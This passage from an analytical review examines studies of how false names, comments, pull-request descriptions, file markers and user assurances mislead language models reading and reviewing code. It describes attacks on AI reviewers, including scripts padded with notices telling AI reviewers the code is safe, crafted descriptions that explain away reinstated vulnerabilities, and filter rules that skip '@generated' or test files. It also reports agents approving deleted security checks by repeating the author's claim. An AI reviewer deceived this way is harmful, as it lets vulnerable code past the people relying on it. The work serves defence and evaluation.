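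A drop in accuracy after renaming variables can also have little to do with the names. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) gave the variables in CRUXEval's functions common names that didn't suit them and asked models to give each function's output without explaining it. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model of December 2025, fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%.

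But GPT-5.2 fell almost as far, to 76.4%, when they rearranged the code instead, and to 79.6% when they changed only the inputs. Even on the original programs and inputs, it scored only 76.2% when the prompt added instructions about data types and error messages. Its 99% score probably depended on familiarity with the published test, so the drop after renaming is poor evidence that it trusted the new names.

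Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used a more controlled design. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. In the first version the label and the code agree, as in this function in the style of theirs:

```python
# Return whether n is even.
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

The second version changes the label, for example from "even" to "odd". The third keeps the label and changes the code, for example from `0` to `1`. The four models tested were CodeLlama, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all open models from 2023 or 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They predicted the output correctly for 73% to 89% of the functions whose label and code agreed, but for only 33% to 64% of those whose label and code conflicted. Many of the wrong answers were those the false label implied.

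The models also wrote unit tests, which are short checks that a function returns the expected value. Conflicts made these less accurate too. Some tests were correct only because the chosen input gave the same result under both readings, so they passed without revealing the mismatch.

Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only pairs that had misled at least one of the four models, so the size of the drop doesn't show how often conflicts mislead models in general. They also didn't include a version with neutral names. When the label and the code agree, a model could answer correctly just by reading the label, so the high scores don't establish that these models could read the code. The study supports the second premise but doesn't test the first.

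### Following a label through the model's layers

The main aim of the study was to find where inside the models the conflict affects the answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. *Activation patching* copies one of these lists from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. For the function above with an input of 4, it works like this:

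1. Prepare two prompts that are identical except for "even" or "odd" in the comment. Both must have the same number of tokens so that their positions match.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save its lists of numbers at every layer.
3. For each run, record how far the model's score for the answer "False" exceeds its score for "True".
4. Run the "even" prompt again, but at one layer and one token, substitute the list saved from the "odd" run. Let the later layers continue from there.
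5. Divide the change in the score gap by the difference between the two original runs. The result, called *recovery*, is 0 if the patch had no effect and 1 if it moved the scores all the way to those of the "odd" run.
6. Repeat for other layers and tokens, and in the opposite direction.

Suppose the gap is −2 in the "even" run and 3 in the "odd" run, and the patch moves it from −2 to 0.6. The recovery is then 2.6 / 5, or 0.52.

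In the output-prediction task, Abdelsalam and colleagues found that patching the changed word worked best around layer 2 (out of 28 or 32), with a median recovery of 1.01. Patching the final token, from which the model produces its answer, worked best around layers 23 to 26, with a median of 1.00. Patching a few other tokens, typically just one per run, gave a median recovery of 0.52 around layers 10 and 11. In an even/odd example with Qwen2.5, that token was the `0` in the code's test.

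The early and late results are close to guaranteed. The changed word is the only difference between the prompts, so replacing its numbers in the early layers is almost the same as editing the prompt. The final token's numbers in the last layers directly determine the answer.

The middle result is more informative because the `0` is the same in both prompts, so its numbers can differ only if the model has mixed in information from the changed label. The label may have altered how the model represented the code itself. That would make the argument's distinction between reading the code and weighing it against the label less clear. Or the model may just be storing the label's meaning at that position for later use. Patching the whole list of numbers can't show which of these happened.

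Patching has other limits. A successful patch shows that changing one position is enough to shift the answer, but other routes might work equally well (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). A weak effect doesn't prove that a part of the model is unimportant, because other parts can compensate when researchers disrupt it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backups in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) and add that patching supports conclusions only about the kind of prompt tested. Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that results can also depend on how researchers alter the prompt and score the answer. The patching described here used small models, and the prompts were short functions with one clear conflict.

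Researchers can test the first premise by *probing*, which means training a simple classifier to recover some fact from a model's internal numbers. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) probed five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, for the job a variable performs, such as adding up values or keeping the best one so far. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the classifiers' ranking score by only 0.6 to 1.7 points out of 100, so the models' information about what a variable does depended little on that variable's own name.

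However, when an edit to the code stopped the variable from doing the job, the classifiers still classified it as doing the job in 68% to 71% of cases. The renaming test also used no false names and left the surrounding names and comments in place.

A model can contain the right answer internally and still output a wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested eight models from the Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The 80 questions gave evidence that contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a classifier recovered the answer that the evidence supported from the model's internal state at least 96.9% of the time. In the DeepSeek model, the classifier was right 97.5% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 47.5% of the time. This result fits the argument, although the evidence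 conflicted with common sense rather than with a label. A classifier can also pick up information that the model never uses to answer.

### False names that survive a correct reading

In Guzmán Lorenzo's tests of March and April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 usually wrote the correct description in a comment beside the false name, which showed without a classifier that it had understood the scrambled code. One of the two JavaScript programs arranged a network diagram by simulating forces between its points. The false names hidden in the scrambled file included `attraction` for a force that pushed points apart and `amplification` for a factor that slowed them down.

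Guzmán Lorenzo tried four versions of the request, three times each. The first simply asked the model to unscramble the code. The other three also told it to verify the names, and one of those warned that the names might be deliberately misleading. The model kept the false names in all 12 runs, although it took longer when told to verify them (52.6 seconds, compared with 36.6 for the plain request).

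Changing the task made much more difference. These are the results for the same program, with five runs per request:

| Request | Runs that kept `attraction` | Runs that kept `amplification` |
|---|---|---|
| Unscramble the code | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The second program finds a route around obstacles. Its false names remained in all five runs when the model was given the ordinary request, and in none when it was asked for a fresh implementation. The fresh versions of both programs kept the formulas or algorithm steps and the key values that Guzmán Lorenzo checked, so the model had not avoided the false names by writing a different program.

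The sample is very small, so the 20% error rate on the first program, which is one run in five, could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The evidence that the request had an effect is stronger than the evidence for the effect's size. If the request made no difference and six of the ten runs kept `attraction` anyway, all five ordinary runs would be among those six only 1 time in 42. For the second program, the chance is 1 in 252. Guzmán Lorenzo also designed the tests and scored the comments alone, knowing which names were false.

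### Training data, effort and copying

In the code that models learn from, a function called `remove_duplicates` usually removes duplicates. A model trained to predict text will learn to use names to predict what code does. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that it then relies too much on names when they are wrong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) that training might teach models a similar lesson about documents.

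Shen and colleagues' own experiments offer some support. They had GPT-3.5-turbo summarise functions after shuffling all the words and symbols into random order, which destroys the program but keeps its vocabulary. The summaries' score for overlap with a human-written description fell only from 18.8 to 15.0. Getting the topic right raises this kind of score, and the researchers saw no comparable pattern in other tasks, but the shuffled names were evidently enough for a rough summary.

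They also trained a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, to summarise code in which placeholders replaced the original names. It scored 16.0 on code with misleading names, compared with 12.3 for a copy trained on the original names. On code with accurate names, it scored 20.7, compared with 22.2 for the copy. These differences are what we would expect if models learn from their training data how much weight to give names.

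Following a name can be sensible when a model reads code unreliably. Suppose that names are right 98% of the time and that a model answering directly, without reasoning first, gets a yes-or-no question about the code right 88% of the time. If the name and the model's reading disagree, exactly one is right. Assuming that their errors are independent, the odds are 0.98 × 0.12 to 0.02 × 0.88, or nearly 7 to 1 in favour of the name. If reasoning raises the accuracy of the reading to 98%, the odds are even, and at 99.8% they are about 10 to 1 in favour of the code. So a model that answers directly may be right to go with the name, but answering directly is a mistake when it could have worked through the code.

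To work out what code does, the model usually has to write out intermediate steps, whereas a label supplies an answer immediately. Liu and Gao favour this kind of explanation and call the problem "a failure to look". An alarming note about a missing check leads the model to check the relevant line, while a reassuring one gives it a reason to move on. The model can refute most false reassurances when asked, which fits this account, as does the CodeCrash finding that written reasoning reduced the harm from altered code.

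The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation. Deepseek-chat did no better when Liu and Gao printed a false reassurance right beside the source line that contradicted it, and Opus 4.6 kept the false names even when it spent longer on the task. Liu and Gao note that a trained tendency to agree with users could make models accept reassuring notes.

Copying explains the Opus results better. A request to unscramble a file is like a request to translate it, and a translator normally carries the names over. Guzmán Lorenzo also tried names with no connection to the programs, such as `combustion` for the repelling force and `invoice` for a method of estimating distance. The model kept these in every run too. It is unlikely to have learned from ordinary code that `combustion` means repulsion, so learned associations between names and behaviour probably don't explain why it kept the name. But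 when all the names came from engineering, the model replaced them in all five runs, perhaps because together they were recognisably from the wrong field.

Copying would also explain why GPT-5.5 often adopted a planted answer that it could repeat, but never did on arithmetic problems it had to work through. It explains less well the results of Shen and colleagues' test with two descriptions, in which the models had no names to copy and only had to pick the sentence that matched the code. Learned associations are the likelier cause of those results.

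## Comments, file markers and pull request text in code review

In code review, a model judges a change, and the person who wrote the change also wrote most of the labels on it. The model sees the changed lines, any comments among them, and the path of each changed file. Review tools usually add text from the pull request. According to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), PR-Agent puts the title, branch name and description into the model's prompt, and CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, uses the title, description and commit messages. Some reviewers are agents that can also open other files and search the project.

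Some of this text is much easier to check than the rest:

| Label | What it might assert | Where a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The code checks the data's length | The surrounding lines |
| Marker or folder name | A tool generated this file | The file itself and the project's build files |
| Description | This change adds tests | The list of changed files |
| Description | The removed check was redundant | Other files in the project |
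| Description | The team has already approved this | Records outside the project, if they exist |

Models miss many flaws even when nobody has tried to hide them, so only a conflict test, in which the text contradicts the code, can show whether a false reassurance does any harm.

### Reassuring comments in short programs

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, ran such a test on comments. Thornton wrote 100 programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one known vulnerability, and prepared them in up to eight versions that differed only in their comments:

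- no comments
- accurate comments, including a warning about the flaw
- neutral comments that didn't mention security
- misleading comments that described the vulnerable code wrongly
- reassuring comments, which claimed an earlier security review or protection elsewhere in the system, and could also ask reviewers not to flag the code
- three more elaborate kinds of reassurance, used on only 30 of the programs: invented review records, long comments that drew attention to harmless code, and technical arguments citing real standards

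Eight models produced 9,366 reviews. Five were commercial models available in February 2026, and three were older open models. The table compares their reviews of bare code with their reviews of code that included the reassuring comments.

| Model | Detection rate, no comments | Detection rate, reassuring comments | Flaws found only without the comments | Flaws found only with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
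| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The change in the share of flaws missed ranged from −5 to +4 percentage points across the eight models, and none was statistically significant. Thornton's test uses only the programs on which a model's result changed. DeepSeek Chat's result changed on six, with one detection lost and five gained. If the comments had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. No other model came closer to significance. With the comments, the eight models together lost 48 detections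 and gained 53.

Thornton also lists 28 "induced misses" across three review prompts. These are flaws that a commercial model found in bare code but missed when the code included the reassuring comments. Fourteen occurred under the standard prompt, but 13 results under that prompt changed in the opposite direction, so most of the 14 may be ordinary variation between runs. One Java program is more likely to show a real effect, because three models missed its flaw only when the comment was present.

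Elaborate comments made little difference to detection when each of the 30 programs that had them was compared with its own bare version. Without that pairing, the comments would have seemed to raise detection by 2 to 11 points, because those 30 programs included no Java and were easier than the rest. Three of the five commercial models found every flaw in them without any comments.

The misleading comments are the most similar to the false names in the earlier experiments, because a reviewer could refute them by reading the code. All five commercial models scored 1 to 4 points lower on code with these comments than on bare code. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the five results are not independent because the models reviewed the same programs.

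Thornton's result is good evidence against a large effect in code like this, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. Each model reviewed each version once per prompt. If the comments had caused a model to lose five detections and gain none, the test would still have fallen just short of significance (p = 0.063).

The scoring could also have hidden some harm. A review counted as detecting a flaw if it contained any of the keywords listed for that flaw. A reassuring comment may name the flaw it denies, so a model that repeated the denial could score a detection. Thornton argues that any scoring bias cancels out because every version was scored with the same keywords, but it doesn't cancel out if only one version's comments contain them. In an audit of 14 reviews of code with the elaborate comments, one was wrongly counted as a detection for this reason. An error rate of 7% would be larger than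 any change in the table, though an estimate from 14 reviews is very rough.

The programs were also only about 15 to 60 lines long, and conventional scanning tools could find every flaw. Thornton included no code without flaws, so the false alarm rates are unknown. Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adapt them to any model.

### Reassurance in real malicious scripts

In March 2026, researchers at Cloudflare, a company that runs customers' small programs on its network, found a script containing thousands of lines of repeated notices in several languages, falsely telling AI reviewers that the code was legitimate and safe. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) classes these notices as prompt injection, but most of the text consisted of claims about the code rather than instructions.

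The researchers then took 100 scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and proxies, and inserted between 1 and 1,000 such notices at random points. They asked seven unnamed models, three flagship and four cheaper, whether each script was malicious. The report doesn't explain why the experiment used 18,400 calls, which is enough to test all 23 versions of every script on eight models rather than seven.

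| Share of the file taken up by notices | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 53.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concludes that a sprinkling of reassurance helps malicious code to pass, while masses of it give the code away. But the rows of this table contain different mixtures of scripts. Suppose 20 notices take up 6 kilobytes. That is 12% of a 50-kilobyte file but only 0.2% of a 3-megabyte one, so large files end up in the "under 1%" row far more often than small ones do. Large files were also much harder to judge even with no notices in them:

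| File size | Scripts | Detection rate, no notices | One notice | 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% with no notices, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20. The 14-point drop in the first table therefore seems to come mostly from file size. The largest files exceeded every model's input limit, so the researchers had to shorten them, which could have removed malicious code. The malicious lines were also often surrounded by thousands of lines of ordinary library code. Detection in the largest files fell by 5 points when they contained 20 notices, which may be a real effect, but there were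 only 33 of these files.

File size also exaggerates the benefit of adding many reassuring notices. Notices can fill half of a file only if the file is small, and the models caught nearly all the small files anyway. When the same scripts go from 0 to 1,000 notices, the average of the seven models rises by about 7 points, from 68% to 75%, instead of the 32 points that the first table suggests.

One cheaper model, which Cloudflare labels "Non-frontier model 1", detected 90% of the malicious scripts without notices, but only 67% with 20 notices and 72% with 1,000. Another cheaper model lost 5 points with 20 notices, one flagship was unchanged, and the other four models improved by 3 to 10 points. These gains and losses partly cancel out in an average over the seven models. Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so it isn't clear whether the first model's 90% reflected skill or a tendency to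 call most scripts malicious.

### Descriptions that explain a flaw away

A pull request's description can do something that a general assurance of safety can't, which is to give a reason for the particular change. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, tested such reasons on real vulnerabilities. They took 150 published security fixes and reversed them, which put the original flaws back. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote 15 different false or misleading accounts of each change, making 2,250 pull requests. The accounts fell into four groups:

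- claims that the reviewer could check against the change, for example that it only tidied the code
- claims that depended on the rest of the project, for example that another function already performed the deleted check
- claims that depended on outside evidence, for example that the team had approved the change earlier
- appeals to urgency, impenetrable jargon and other attempts to discourage careful reading

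Eight agents reviewed the pull requests. They could read and search the project's files, and their prompt asked them to approve or reject each change but did not mention security. Melo and colleagues measured a *refusal rate*, the share of these pull requests that an agent rejected, and a *security reason rate*, which counts only rejections that identified the underlying vulnerability. Another model judged the agents' stated reasons.

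Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 rejected about 70% or more of the changes, regardless of the accompanying description. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast did worse, falling below 40% with the most effective descriptions, which claimed earlier approval, a bug fix or compatibility with another package. The weaker agents also differed in what misled them. Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of the changes presented with an emotional appeal, whereas DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%.

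Agents sometimes rejected a change without finding the flaw. When a description claimed that tests covered the change, GPT-5.4-nano often rejected the change because the tests were missing. The objection was sensible, but an attacker could meet it by adding tests. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in over 80% of cases involving SQL injection, where an outsider's input can alter a database command. For use-after-free flaws, where a program uses memory it has already released, they did so in only 30% and 20% of cases, respectively.

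Strict grading accounts for some of these low figures. When a change removed a check on how much memory the program could read, agents often described the error correctly but did not explain how an attacker could use it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces another benchmark that scores the identification of the flaw separately from the evidence for it, which would help distinguish a partial diagnosis from none.

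Some of the approvals closely fit the definition of over-reliance. Agents noticed that a change deleted a security check, repeated the author's explanation that something else provided the same protection, and approved the change without looking for that protection, even though they had the tools to search for it. By contrast, the agents couldn't confirm claims about an earlier approval from the project, but they could have said so instead of treating the approval as a fact.

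The benchmark has no neutral control, such as an accurate or empty description. The closest is a description of one or two sentences that presents the return of a vulnerability as routine maintenance. The refusal rates therefore can't show how many of the flaws an agent would have missed without a misleading description.

Melo and colleagues compare accounts with one another, and report that GLM-5 rejected under other accounts over 80% of the changes it approved when told of an earlier approval. Chance could contribute to this too, because each agent reviewed each pull request once. An agent that approved one request in five at random would also reject most of the changes it had approved if it reviewed them again.

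The rates also depend on how the pull requests were filtered. To focus on difficult cases, the researchers ran all 2,250 past Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano and kept only the 1,062 that at least one of them approved. Both models were also among the eight scored. Because both had rejected the other 1,188, their scores are lower on the retained set than on the full one. If Haiku rejected 40% of the retained requests, for example, its rejection rate on all 2,250 would be 72%. The other six agents would probably have scored higher on the full set too, but the size of the difference is unknown.

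The filter also affects the comparison between accounts. A change described as simple tidying stayed in the set only if it got past one of the two models despite a fairly weak account, which suggests that its flaw was hard to spot. Changes with more persuasive accounts stayed in with easier flaws too. The mix of flaws therefore differs between accounts, and the real gap between weak and persuasive accounts is probably wider than the reported one.

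*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of control that SEVRA-Bench lacks. The researchers reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities into copies of 20 real projects, with descriptions that only listed the changed files. Claude Code, running on Claude 4.5 models, rejected 16 of its 17 changes, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three approvals to a bug in its pipeline, and it rejected all three changes after they simulated a fix. So at least these two reviewers could usually recognise a reversed security fix when the description offered no justification for it.

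### Names and markers that decide what gets reviewed

A label can also hide a flaw without misleading the model, if the software around the model uses the label to decide what to send for review. Such rules save money and are often sensible. For example, few reviewers would read a lock file, which is a long machine-written list of package versions, line by line. GitHub says its Copilot reviewer skips dependency files, logs, SVG images and files in folders typically reserved for third-party or automatically generated code.

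Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined how 12 open-source scanners select and filter code, including two that Evron helps to maintain. The study concerned the ordinary software around the models, so most of it required no model at all. Several of the rules treated a name as settling what a file was:

- Rivian's ai-sast skipped any path containing "log", and so never scanned a file called `auth/login.py`.
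- Six scanners chose files by their extensions, in some cases only when reviewing a proposed change, and ignored code in a file without one.
- A version of Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review from February 2026 removed a file's changes if the marker "@generated" appeared anywhere in them, even if a person had written the code.
- OpenAnt and Visa's scanner skipped files in test folders by default.

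The last of these rules was the least misleading, because both scanners recorded the number of skipped files in their results. In most of the other cases, the report gave no sign of the omission. Evron constructed a vulnerable file that six scanners dropped without passing its code to a model, and only Visa's scanner recorded this in its report. Evron found these rules by inspecting particular versions of the software and did not estimate how often they hide real flaws.

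Cloudflare's internal AI reviewer skips files with a "generated" marker in their first few lines, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). It makes an exception for database migrations, which tools often mark as generated even though they change the database's structure. It also gives a full review to any change in a folder whose name suggests security. A misleading folder name wastes little money, since a full review averaged $1.68 and a review of a trivial change $0.20, but a wrong label that makes the reviewer skip a file can do far more harm.

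No published experiment appears to change only a file's name or folder and measure whether a model still finds the flaw in it. Alexopoulos and colleagues withheld file names from the models in a separate controlled study, which removed any effect of the names but didn't measure it. A direct test would show a model the same vulnerable function once as `src/payments.py` and once as `tests/payments.py`, and ask separately whether the code contains the flaw and how urgent it is. The model could reasonably give the test file a lower priority, since customers never run it, but the path shouldn't affect whether the model finds the flaw.

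### Why the results differ

File size explains most of the apparent conflict between Thornton and Cloudflare. In Cloudflare's results for scripts under 500 kilobytes, 20 reassuring notices left detection unchanged or slightly higher, which agrees with Thornton. Detection was poor in the largest files with or without the notices.

Models also differ in how easily they are misled, but their general skill doesn't reliably predict this. In Thornton's test, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found barely half the flaws and was no easier to mislead than Opus 4.6. In SEVRA-Bench, the weaker agents approved many more of the explained changes, but there was no control, and some of that gap must reflect failure to recognise the flaws. There is little evidence on the newest models. Evron ran one scanner three times with gpt-6-astra, a later OpenAI model, on code with a comment claiming the code was safe, and in one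 run the scanner dropped a real flaw. Three runs are too few to show how often that would happen or how much the comment contributed.

The kind of claim probably matters more. SEVRA-Bench suggests that claims the reviewer can't check are the most persuasive. Yet Thornton's reassuring comments included such claims, about approvals and protections outside the file, and had almost no effect. The difference may be how much a reviewer can tell from the code alone. Thornton's programs contained visible, standard flaws. If a program builds a database command directly from untrusted input, a reviewer has good reason to flag it whatever protection may exist elsewhere. A change that deletes a check is more ambiguous, because programmers sometimes remove redundant checks, and the programmer's explanation is evidence of whether this check was redundant.

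The two studies also gave the models different tasks. Thornton's prompt told them to look for vulnerabilities, and they faced no penalty for listing one. Melo and colleagues asked them to decide whether to accept the change and never mentioned security. Neither study varied the task while keeping the code and the claims the same, so their results can't separate the effect of the task from that of the claims.

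Results from the two review pipelines suggest that a specific explanation is more persuasive than a general assurance. Alexopoulos and colleagues added standard statements to the 33 changes, such as claims that an expert had written the code or that it was correct, in every combination. Over 264 tests, these produced one new approval, which didn't recur in any of five repeat reviews. Claude Code had approved one change with a bare description, but rejected it when the description claimed a security improvement, because the code weakened security.

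The two pipelines approved 15 of the 33 changes when each had an unrevised description written specifically for it, compared with 4 when the description was bare. When the author could revise a rejected description in response to the review, 32 of the 33 known flaws eventually got past the pipelines.

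## Whether labels change what a model detects or how readily it objects

A reassuring label can make a reviewer miss a flaw in two ways. It can make the reviewer worse at telling faulty code from sound code, which is a loss of *discrimination*. Or it can leave that ability intact but make the reviewer less willing to object to any code, which is a drop in *readiness to flag*. Both effects lower the detection rate, so distinguishing them also requires testing the reviewer on sound code and measuring the false alarm rate. Thornton, Cloudflare and SEVRA-Bench tested only faulty or malicious code, so their results can't show which effect occurred.

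Suppose a reviewer flags 84% of faulty functions and 16% of sound ones, and a label then cuts its detection rate to 50%. The false alarm rate shows what happened:

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Label lowers readiness only | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Label removes discrimination only | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory treats a reviewer as flagging an item whenever the evidence against it exceeds a threshold. The number d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures discrimination, as the distance between the typical evidence for faulty items and for sound ones. The number c measures where the threshold lies, and a higher c means less readiness to flag. Both come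 from the two rates:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2.

The fix depends on which of the two a label has changed. A team can make a model object more readily by asking it to report weaker suspicions, but no choice of threshold will restore a lost ability to tell faulty contents from sound ones.

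This distinction also matters when comparing models. Liu and Gao had the same DeepSeek model audit 374 functions, half of them vulnerable, with its reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning raised the detection rate from 45% to 78%, but it also raised the share of all functions flagged from 36% to 69%, which implies that the false alarm rate rose from about 27% to about 60%. The value of d′ is roughly 0.5 in both modes.

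These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of item. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal variation in every model tested, so small differences in d′ mean little, especially between models that differ greatly in readiness.

### When the prompt says the code is safe

Besides testing review pipelines, Alexopoulos and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones from real projects. The median file had 707 lines, and the median patch changed only five. Six models judged every file under five prompts, giving 14,910 answers. One prompt was neutral. The other four hinted that the code might contain vulnerabilities, stated firmly that it contained a particular type, hinted that it was secure, or stated firmly that particular types were absent.

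The table compares the neutral prompt with the firm assurance. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Neutral: vulnerable files flagged | Neutral: patched files flagged | d′ | Assured: vulnerable files flagged | Assured: patched files flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.0 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 0.3 |
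| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 0.2 | 53.8% | 49.2% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 0.2 | 79.4% | 66.4% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.2 | 75.5% | 54.9% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 0.5 | 88.8% | 71.2% | 0.7 |

The assurance mainly changed how readily GPT-4o-mini flagged files. The model flagged 240 of the 247 vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and 9 under the assurance. But it flagged patched files at nearly the same rates, with a gap of 0.4 percentage points under the neutral prompt and 1.6 under the assurance. It could barely tell vulnerable files from patched ones under either prompt, so the drop in detections doesn't reflect a lost ability to find vulnerabilities.

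Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, shows the same pattern across all five prompts. It flagged between 8.5% and 83.4% of vulnerable files, depending on the prompt, but that share was never more than 3.3 percentage points above the share of patched files it flagged.

The gap widened for both Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, from 1.7 to 20.6 points for Sonnet and from 7.7 to 17.6 for Opus. This doesn't show that the assurance made them better reviewers, because when a model flags nearly everything, both rates are close to 100% and can't differ by much. If it then flags less readily, an existing difference can appear. Opus's d′ hardly changed. Sonnet's rose from 0.2 to 0.6, but with this many files the margin of error on that change is about 0.5 either way.

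Alexopoulos and colleagues also compared the models' stated reasons with the actual vulnerabilities. Only 42.4% of Sonnet's flags on vulnerable files named the right problem under the neutral prompt, compared with 58.5% under the firm assurance. Multiplied by the detection rates, these figures mean that Sonnet correctly identified the flaw in about 41% of the vulnerable files before the assurance and 44% after it. For Opus, the figures are 52% and 55%. So although Sonnet's detection rate fell by 22 points, it found about as many of the known flaws as before, because the flags it stopped raising had mostly given the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini, however, missed nearly all the known flaws after the assurance. Eight of its nine remaining flags were correct, but they covered only 3% of the vulnerable files.

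The researchers examined 240 flags on patched files from the neutral prompt and found that 25% pointed to a real bug other than the patched one. For Opus the share was 57.5%, so if the sample is typical, its actual false alarm rate was closer to 37% than 88%. The vulnerable version of a file usually contains the same extra bugs, so flags on them raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate and hide any ability to find the flaw under study. The low d′ values show that the models' yes-or-no verdicts rarely depended on the patch, but they don't show that the models can't find bugs.

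The assurance also came from the prompt, in effect from the user. Trusting the user is more reasonable than trusting a comment by an unknown contributor, and a model may treat a firm statement in a request as a hint about the expected answer. When the prompt contained only a hint that the code was secure, detection fell by less than 2 points for four of the models, but by 23 for GPT-4o-mini and 54 for Haiku.

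### Author names, task wording and earlier verdicts

Shahriar and colleagues tested statements closer to those that review tools pass along. Their eight models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with five open models. The main test used 435 pairs of functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real C and C++ functions before and after a security fix. They varied three things, each with a reassuring and an alarming version:

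- the author, for example a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer
- the wording of the task, for example a reminder that false alarms cause delays or that missed vulnerabilities cause breaches
- an earlier verdict, for example that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable

They measured susceptibility as the difference in detection rate between the two versions, divided by the detection rate under a neutral prompt. For example, DeepSeek V3.1 detected 20.3% of the vulnerable C/C++ functions after an earlier "safe" verdict, 45.7% after a "vulnerable" one and 32.6% under the neutral prompt, so its susceptibility was 78%. Dividing by the neutral rate exaggerates the effect on models that flag little. Averaged across all models, two versions of each prompt and three programming languages, susceptibility was 18.4% for author reputation, 33.2% for task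 wording and 23.5% for earlier verdicts. The task wording made no claim about the code, so the 33.2% figure does not measure the effect of labels.

GPT-5.2's detection rate moved opposite to the expected direction. It was higher when the author was labeled a security engineer (94.0%) than a junior developer (89.6%), and lower after a "vulnerable" verdict (81.1%) than after a "safe" one (90.3%).

False alarms rose and fell with detection. Across the 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, each extra percentage point of detection came with 0.99 points of false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the cues change how readily a model flags code without improving its ability to tell vulnerable code from sound code. GPT-5.2's explanations support this. It flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt named the security engineer as the author, and it identified the real flaw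 in two of them and reported something clearly wrong in five.

Information about the author's reputation changed how often models flagged flaws that require following a program's state by 17.0 points, compared with 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. A shift in the threshold for objecting would produce this difference, because it changes the verdict on borderline cases first.

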